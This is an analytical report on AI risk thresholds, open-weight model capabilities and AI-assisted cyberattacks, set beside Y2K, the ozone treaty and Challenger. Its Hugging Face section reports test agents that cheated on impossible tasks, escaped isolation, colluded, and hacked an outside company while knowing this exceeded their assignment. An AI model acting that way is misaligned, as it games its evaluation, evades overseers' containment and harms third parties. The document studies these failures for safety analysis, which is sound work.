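| OpenAI's High cyber level | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on short tasks only | Matched the first model that OpenAI treated as High |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | September 2026 | None | Six to seven months' lag would mean about spring 2027 |

The virology scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's open model, Beam, with 12 others. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models did better than the typical expert. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, in August 2025, so for 16 months people have been able to get expert-level answers about pathogens from a model running on their own hardware.

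The lack of a catastrophe in those months is unsurprising, since unfiltered models with similar abilities barely helped the novices in the Active Site trial.

It is less clear whether any open model has met the companies' biological thresholds, because those thresholds concern practical help to people. Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

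Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it was so small and had no group that used only the internet. One of the ten people scored high, which is compatible with a true share of high scorers anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. That person's result also matters more than the average, because anyone who came close to making such a virus would be exceptional too.

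Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which its policy defines as adding no material risk beyond comparable open models. This rating doesn't show whether Beam exceeds a fixed threshold. If every developer compares its model with those already released, capabilities can rise a long way without any single release looking dangerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases from one release to the next can add up. Z.ai developed the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

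The evidence on hacking is better, because government testers ran the models themselves. GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed that attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Forkast reported that Kimi K3's weights became public on 27 July 2026.

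Open models have therefore been close to the High cyber level since the summer of 2026, and some may be past it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. It then made the weights available for anyone to download.

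### How much weaker the safeguards are

Most open models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone tampers with them. In Reflection AI's tests, ten of 13 models refused at most 36% of high-risk biological requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused to build working attacks when tested as an agent.

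Developers of open models can still remove dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the most durable protections for open models, because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned, but they can supply the missing information themselves. If K3.1 Pro causes no serious harm, the filtering is unlikely to be the main reason, since the model kept about nine-tenths of its score.

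Models that companies run on their own computers also have incomplete safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, sent 27 leading models requests covering 152 kinds of terrorist misuse and graded nearly 2,500 responses. *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC Sentinel, July 2026) reports that almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift. A response gave uplift if it added something to what a person could find in ordinary public sources.

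Peter Bergen later summarized the results in CTC Sentinel as counts of models. He wrote that 15 of the 27 models gave information beyond what was public, and that a third gave "real assistance" with making or planning a mass-casualty weapon. His summary differs from the original, which counted responses and covered terrorism in general. A third of all responses could come from a few very compliant models or from nearly all of them complying occasionally, and most of the requests may have had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

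*Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026) reports that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. Removing safeguards therefore makes a large difference to what a model will answer. But the test used single requests, and a determined user whose request fails can rephrase it or try another model. The difference between models with and without safeguards is therefore smaller for that user than the test suggests.

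### Whether attackers use the open models

Tse and colleagues think the added risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They also point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so others don't have to do the hardest part themselves.

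Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the best models. At that rate, a home computer could run a model about as capable overall as o3 by April 2026.

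Most known misuse still involves hosted models, which a company runs for its users. Threat reports cover only the companies' own users, but the former Boko Haram members also described using ordinary accounts. People who can get round a hosted model's refusals have little reason to run a model themselves. Terrorists' light use of open models may therefore be a sign that hosted safeguards are easy to evade.

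Criminal hackers seem quicker to adopt open models. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking, according to a consultant in GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test*.

Attackers choose their own models, unlike participants in a controlled trial, who are assigned to a group. Those with the worst intentions have the most reason to choose a model without safeguards. Even if users of open models caused most of the harm, the safeguards on hosted models might only have moved attackers to open ones. To show that safeguards reduced harm, researchers would need evidence that total harm was lower than it would have been without them.

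### Barriers that apply to everyone

Comparing people who use open-weight models with people who use ChatGPT tests only the AI companies' own safeguards, because other barriers apply to both groups. Police investigate plots regardless of which model the plotters used. A supplier that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse someone using an open model with its safeguards removed as easily as someone using ChatGPT, and both still need a laboratory. If neither group causes a catastrophe, these outside barriers may have stopped both.

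Supporters of the safeguards explanation can accept that result if they meant safeguards in general, but it is a problem for those who credit the AI companies alone. The forecasters' estimate of 0.4% a year with safeguards doesn't help separate the effect of the companies' safeguards from that of others, because the forecasters assumed closed models and mandatory DNA screening together.

Tse and colleagues treat these outside protections as a separate factor, which they call societal resilience. On their account, the same open model can be below the risk threshold in a society with good defences and above it in one without them. If a developer concluded from the lack of attacks that it didn't need its own safeguards, it would be relying on defences that other people maintain.

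Models may also weaken those defences. Reflection AI ran a simulated test of whether models could get dangerous DNA sequences past screening, and Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46%. Nobody ordered any DNA, and commercial suppliers may use better checks. But if models get better at evading screening, it will be less effective against all attackers, especially those whose model never refuses.

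### What the comparison shows so far

Suppose someone claims that company safeguards alone have prevented a catastrophic epidemic, and that without them the risk would be 50% a year. Open models with an expert-level virology score have been available since at least April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. If every would-be attacker had used such a model, the claim would imply a 63% chance of eight months without a catastrophe. Starting from even odds between this claim and a claim of almost no risk, eight months without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the safeguards claim to 39%. If only a tenth of would-be attackers had used such a model, the probability would fall to 49%.

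Eight months without a catastrophe barely weaken a more modest claim, such as that the risk is 1.5% a year without company safeguards and 0.4% with them. Even if every attacker used an open model, those months would lower the probability of the 1.5% figure only from 50% to 49.8%.

The newest models have been open for an even shorter time. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 offered significant uplift. If open models' biological abilities are only about three months behind, an equally capable open model may have become available in November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. If the gap is eight to ten months, no such model is available yet.

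### When the comparison would become informative

For biology, waiting for enough evidence would take far too long. Righetti's rates imply two or three attempts a year. If one in five involved an open model with its safeguards removed, there would be about one such attempt every two years. By the rule of three, 30 failures in a row would show that the chance of success was probably below 10%, but 30 attempts would take about 60 years.

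A laboratory trial could test the safeguards directly. Researchers could give one group an open model with its refusals removed, a second an equally capable hosted model with its filters on, and a third only the internet. All three would do harmless tasks that the filters would have to treat as dangerous. If the first group did much better than the second, the safeguards would be blocking useful help. If all three did equally well, the models would be giving no useful help beyond what the internet provides.

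Each new open model helps test whether safeguards are preventing cyberattacks, because open models reach a given level of skill several months after closed ones. If attacks that need that skill are rare while only protected models have it, and become common once an open model catches up, the safeguards were probably preventing them. If several open models catch up without any such increase, safeguards become a less likely explanation. However, AISI and others encourage defenders to repair their systems during the months in between, which complicates the test.

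Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used. That is difficult when a model runs privately, because the developer has no logs and users can remove the watermarks that might identify it, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) already keeps a suitable kind of record, with more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Sorting such cases by whether the attackers used a hosted model or ran their own would show how many had left the protected services.

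The next important test will come when an open model reaches the Critical cyber level. At the current lag, that would happen around March or April 2027, though AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

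## Harm that did follow: cyberattacks and agents that left their test environments

AI has already begun to cause harm in cybersecurity. Attackers are active every day, so if models have made hacking easier, the effect should be visible within months, whereas the same effect in biology could stay hidden for centuries.

### How quickly a rise would show

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, according to ADS Group's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025). If AI had since raised that rate by half, we would expect about 77 such attacks in three months instead of 51. If attacks are independent of one another, a count of 51 would be about 120 times as probable at the old rate as at the higher one. Equally strong evidence against a 50% rise in a 0.3% annual risk of biological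 catastrophe would require about 3,200 years without one.

A rise in cyberattacks is easier to detect than to explain. The British count more than doubled from 89 the year before, and it did so before February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking. If the count doubled again, AI would be one of several possible causes.

### Why the loss totals can't settle it

Money is a worse measure than the number of attacks. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate worldwide damage at $500 billion, with an interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to Anterola and colleagues, this estimate draws on a review of 27 earlier ones and combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. A 10% rise would add $50 billion, as much as fifty disasters that each cost $1 billion, but the total of $550 billion would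 still be near the middle of the interval.

The interval describes uncertainty about the level of damage in one year. If researchers repeated the same method every year, many of its errors would recur, so they might detect a change smaller than the interval's width. But the method counts spending on defence as part of the damage, so the total would rise if companies bought more protection after reading about AI, even if attackers did nothing new.

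In 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses. This is about 3% of the worldwide estimate, and Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. A 10% rise in the FBI's figure would be easy to see, but it could mean more crime or just more victims reporting it.

### A marked rise since September

Until the autumn of 2026, AI had visibly helped defenders more than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts still had not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number defenders were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks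 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true. People who would have attacked anyway may have switched to AI tools, which would leave the total number of attacks about the same, or victims' reports may take weeks to reach the agency. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise.

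According to the agency's account in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers run software that security teams built to test their own defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The resulting agents are faster and more thorough than human attackers and cost little to run. One such tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. But the agents exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also easy to detect, at least for now.

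OpenAI's High level is partly about this kind of change. A model meets it by removing the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Cheap automated attacks became noticeably more common about seven months after the first model reached that level, which is evidence against the view that the level was set too low. The evidence is weaker because many victims had neglected basic security, so a model below the High level might have been enough to attack them.

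The timing also fits the idea that safeguards had been holding attackers back, because the first open model close to the High level appeared in June. However, the attack software was spreading too, and the NCSC blames the combination. Separating the effect of the model from that of the software would require a count of attacks by model and by tool.

Even a large rise in attacks would not necessarily cause mass casualties. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Criminals who want money will probably use AI to steal more of it.

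### A hardened network for $168

The best models' abilities are now well ahead of what the NCSC sees in real attacks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and its successor defeated. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design.

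| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At these prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 attempts with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned, and nobody was defending the network. The lack of defenders may matter a great deal, because a model that always gets into an unguarded network might set off alarms in a guarded one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, Astra solved every task in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 52% for evading detection, compared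 with Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although Astra did not break into fully hardened targets.

The public also faces safeguards that AISI had switched off. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an about even chance of at least one success in eight tries. This probably overstates the risk, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a single answer falls far short of a completed attack.

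### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that were more than ten years old and could let an outsider take over a server. Mihail Kirov, an engineer who audited PHP in 2024, recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in the same part of the code at the time. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the maintainers left them unfixed because researchers then thought nobody could exploit such bugs. In 2026 three teams, at least one of them using AI, independently turned the defect into a working attack within six weeks.

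This is a clear case of latent danger. The weakness had been in publicly readable code since 2012, but it caused no known harm until searching for a way to exploit it took little effort. Fourteen years without an attack did not prove that the code was safe.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, and Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had broken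 into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there was still no mass exploitation.

On 25 October, intruders took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream suspected a group linked to China, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Dream found Anthropic's coding tool on the attackers' machines, along with an attack tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that other attackers, who also seem to have used AI agents, obtained password data from a European government body. Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s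 Attack Path* (2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same line of attack in November.

On 22 October, no known break-in contradicted the view that the alarm had been exaggerated. A break-in occurred within the next three days, but the public didn't learn of it until 28 October. Cyberattacks may take hours, but news of them takes longer to emerge, and quiet intruders may go unnoticed for months.

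Still, the damage was far smaller than people had feared, and Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still left open whether the emergency was real or an overreaction. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites, and Japanese banks had gone offline. These precautions and the quick fixes may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too awkward to use on a large scale.

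Servers that nobody updated could help decide between the two explanations. Many still ran outdated versions of PHP, and if attackers mostly left those alone too, the fixes can't be the main reason for the limited damage. But hosting companies and security firms also put temporary protection in front of customers' sites, so a server without the fix may still have been protected. The attack of 25 October gives some support to the other explanation. The intruders found about 19,000 exposed firewalls of the kind they wanted, narrowed the list to 240, and gained control of 25. They had built their attack for one manufacturer's product and would presumably have had to do more work to attack another's.

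### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI experiment, and no criminal was directing them. The experiment started on 8 July, with tens of thousands of agents attempting hacking exercises. Some exercises had mistakenly been made impossible to solve. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and discovered one another through a shared system that they used to install software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

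Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers honestly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the answers the agents had already worked out would have passed. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway.

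METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says no removal affected its conclusions except where noted.

The break-in was harmful because the agents compromised the systems of a company that was not taking part in the test. It was a near miss for a catastrophe only if something much worse could easily have happened, and there is little evidence of that. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and wider damage would not have helped them get it. But it is unclear what would have limited them if they had been pursuing a different goal. The attack died down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

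The incident is a warning, and strong evidence against assuming that agents will stay inside a test or that separated agents won't work together against it. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport blames the company more than the technology. He compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He is right that OpenAI could have avoided the break-in, and in most of that summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. But if four leading companies all failed to contain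 their models, poor containment is normal in AI development, and a safety policy has to work despite it.

None of the triggers that models have met concerns agents acting without permission. The closest is OpenAI's cyber threshold. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiment, as High, and its policy doesn't require safeguards during development at that level. The break-in happened during internal testing, so the trigger for internal protection was set too high for this danger.

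Lowering the threshold might not be enough. A hacking score measures how well a model does its assigned task, but the agents caused harm by doing something else. Together they also reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. A threshold for this kind of danger would need a test of what large groups of agents do when they can't complete their task honestly.

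### What counts as a catastrophe

Harm has occurred since models met the triggers but, as far as anyone knows, no catastrophe has. The two events can be compared under several definitions.

| Definition | PHP attacks | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Any damage to outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| Over $1 billion in total costs, including defenders' costs | Possible, but there is no reliable total | No sign of it |
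| California's limit: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known case | No |
| A mass-casualty event | No | No |

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, it does a billion dollars of damage about every 18 hours. California's law applies its billion-dollar limit to a single incident, so the combined damage from separate incidents doesn't count, however much of it is due to AI.

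The kind of cost also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owners of ten million websites each spent $100 worth of work on the PHP emergency, or $1 billion in total. The worldwide estimate of cybercrime would include that sum because it covers the cost of responding to attacks, but the Californian limit would not because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, it covers property damage. People who think the emergency was a false alarm could attribute the $1 billion to exaggerated fear.

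The law also requires an AI model to have contributed materially to the harm. In the PHP case, researchers used AI to find out how dangerous the flaws were and told the maintainers, but the details then leaked. If criminals had caused a billion dollars in damage with the leaked details, without using a model themselves, lawyers could dispute whether AI had contributed materially.

A per-incident limit suits biological weapons, where one success could kill thousands, better than hacking, where the damage can be spread across many small incidents. If AI led to 1,000 extra break-ins a year that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near California's limit. A developer that looked only for catastrophes would find none, and could conclude that its cyber threshold had been too cautious.

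## Cases outside AI: prevented disasters and near misses

Engineers, doctors and governments have often spent heavily to prevent a disaster that then did not happen. Afterwards they had to ask, as AI developers do now, whether the precautions had worked or the danger had never been that large. Some could answer with measurements, while others still disagree about the answer.

### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

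In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seat belts lower everyone's yearly chance of dying in a car from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a country of 50 million people, they would save 5,000 lives a year, but 9,999 of every 10,000 people would get no benefit from wearing one that year.

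Most people now use the phrase to mean that successful prevention makes the original threat look exaggerated. The German virologist Christian Drosten used it this way in April 2020, when people were saying Germany had overreacted to COVID-19, according to Business Insider (2020). Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. This is the sense that matters for AI thresholds and the only one used below.

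The paradox explains why a necessary precaution can look wasteful afterward. It can't show that any particular precaution was necessary, because a useless one can also be followed by no disaster, just as the sun returns after an eclipse whether or not villagers beat drums.

### What the Y2K repairs found

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, would cut off electricity, erase bank records and ground aircraft. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though the evidence for them is poor. On 1 January 2000 there were hundreds of small failures and no disaster.

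The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argued that the repairs had averted serious failures. Neither was neutral, since Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999 and Thomas had led international Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte.

Thomas's best evidence comes from organisations that tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler car factory, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. These tests showed directly what an unrepaired system would do, so the repairs almost certainly prevented those failures. It is less certain how much harm the repairs prevented, because a reactor that shuts itself down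 is in a safe state, and Quiggin points out that engineers design critical equipment to fail that way.

Other tests made the danger look smaller. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about a tenth used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three controllers, would have gone wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the forecast to 0.001%. For the roughly seven billion embedded systems that existed in 1996, that change reduces the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

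The Senate committee still thought the spending justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't make the forecast right. A company that triggers its AI safeguards as a precaution can use the same defence if the model later proves harmless.

Some faults remained after the repairs. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries. From January 2000, laboratory software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Nobody noticed until a health visitor saw an unusual number of babies with the condition. A faulty repair caused another failure, leaving the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

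### The countries that spent little

Quiggin argues mainly by comparison with places that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries around the new year. Little went wrong in those countries, or in the many small businesses that had made no preparations. Down To Earth also cites South Korea and Russia as countries that did little and had no serious problems.

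One reply is that Italy did more than this suggests. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, according to figures that Thomas quotes. That is $97 per telephone line, about half the $195 spent in the United States, so Italy was far from a case of no treatment. (Telephone lines are used as a proxy for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted.)

The spending gap was much wider between some other countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had helped set up, adjusted spending in 50 countries for the number of automated systems in each, and got $318 for Sweden and $2 for Bulgaria. But late starters also paid less for the same work. Repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and by the end of the repair effort automated tools had cut that to a few cents. If Sweden paid $1.50 a line and Bulgaria paid 3 cents (invented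 figures within those ranges), Bulgaria would have done about a third as much repair work per system as Sweden while spending less than a hundredth as much.

Thomas adds that companies and countries that started late benefited from repairs made elsewhere, because early starters had already pressed suppliers to correct their products. A shop in Naples that installed the latest version of its accounting program got the repair without spending anything on Y2K. Comparing Italy with America therefore understates the value of the repairs, because Italy benefited from them too.

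Quiggin answers that this reply undermines the case for the spending. If it was essential to check vast numbers of devices, repairs in America could not have protected a lift in Rome. And if it was safe to wait for others to fix the software, Australia should have waited too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. His first point is a good argument against checking every fax machine. His second applies to Australia but not to everyone, since somebody had to build the tools and find out which devices were safe.

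Others suspect that foreign countries had more Y2K failures than they reported. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries, including Britain and Australia, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some. The committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Embarrassment may explain why some small failures went unreported, but no country could have hidden a national blackout.

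Quiggin also argued from the timing of failures. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero, even without further repairs. That estimate is too confident because, by the rule of three, no critical failures in 1999 is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and therefore with six in 2000. Six would still have been far from the collapse some people predicted, so the 1999 record was a good reason to doubt the worst forecasts.

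### Why the Y2K argument never ended

Thomas and Quiggin disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and that systems depended on one another less than people had feared. Quiggin accepts that systems which had to run without interruption needed repair in advance. They disagree about the other systems, such as payroll programs and office computers, which Quiggin would have fixed only after faults appeared. Repairs prevented failures in the systems that had failed when staff moved the clock forward, but the threat from embedded chips was exaggerated.

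Officials had little reason to find out which description fitted the rest. Quiggin explains that anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a failure and get little credit for the savings, while anyone who recommended a full programme of repairs was safe because they could always credit their own work when nothing went wrong. The Australian and American governments published short reports that praised the effort without comparing its costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

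### How scientists showed what the ozone treaty prevented

The treaty that saved the ozone layer has a much stronger claim to have prevented a disaster. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising to that height and destroying the ozone. Sunlight breaks a CFC molecule apart and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in another reaction and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

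Chemists could test each of these reactions in a laboratory. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Two years later, researchers flew instruments into the depleted region and found less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide, a product of the first reaction. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later phased out CFCs.

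In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened if ozone-destroying chemicals had never been regulated. They assumed that production of the chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In the model, the world lost 67% of its 1980 ozone by 2065, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled by about 2060 in northern summers outside the tropics.

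Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, and the 3% growth rate is an assumption. Companies might have given up CFCs anyway, and the United States had already banned them in most spray cans in the 1970s. But a lower rate would mostly delay the damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists could also check the same chemistry against the real atmosphere, where chlorine levels peaked in the 1990s and then fell as the treaty took effect.

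In 2018 researchers reported, based on atmospheric measurements, that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell again. An AI developer has no comparable way to measure would-be attackers who get past its filters.

Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, which is the main reason scientists could show that a disaster had been prevented. They could measure CFC production, chlorine and ozone every year, and each measurement tested part of the theory long before any disaster. Rare attacks have no similar quantity to track unless someone counts attempts or near misses.

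However, the theory had not predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica, because chemists had left out reactions that take place on the surface of icy clouds. The early forecasts therefore underestimated how large the danger was and how quickly it would develop, which shows that knowing how a harm comes about doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its size.

### Lucky escapes that look like successes

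Treating a lucky escape as proof of safety is the opposite mistake from doubting that prevention worked when it did. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this mistake in experiments published in 2008.

In one experiment, people including students and NASA staff rated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the outcome differed. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a fault the manager had failed to investigate would have ruined the mission if the spacecraft had not happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the same fault ruined the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

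In another experiment, participants had to choose whether to drive a Mars rover on through bad weather or stop and wait. Those who had learned of earlier near misses judged driving less risky, and more of them chose to drive.

Surviving a danger can be evidence of safety. If nobody knows how dangerous a storm is, a rover that survives several of them is evidence that storms are fairly safe. But it is a mistake to record only whether disaster struck, because near misses are evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed rocket design destroys 5% of flights, damages a seal without destroying the rocket in another 30%, and causes no trouble in the rest. A sound design never destroys a rocket and damages a seal in 3% of flights. Knowing only that a rocket came back gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which is very slight evidence against the flaw. Learning that its seal was damaged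 changes the ratio to 10 in favour of the flaw.

### The Challenger launch

The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had found heat damage to these rings on seven of the 24 earlier flights, all of which had landed safely.

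The damage should not have happened at all, but managers came to treat it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance". On one flight, gas burned a third as deep into a ring as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so managers claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that a ring designed not to burn has no safety factor once it starts burning.

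The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. The company's managers overruled them, and the air was at 36°F (2°C) when the shuttle took off. The two sides had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage. Those included both warm and cold days, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300.

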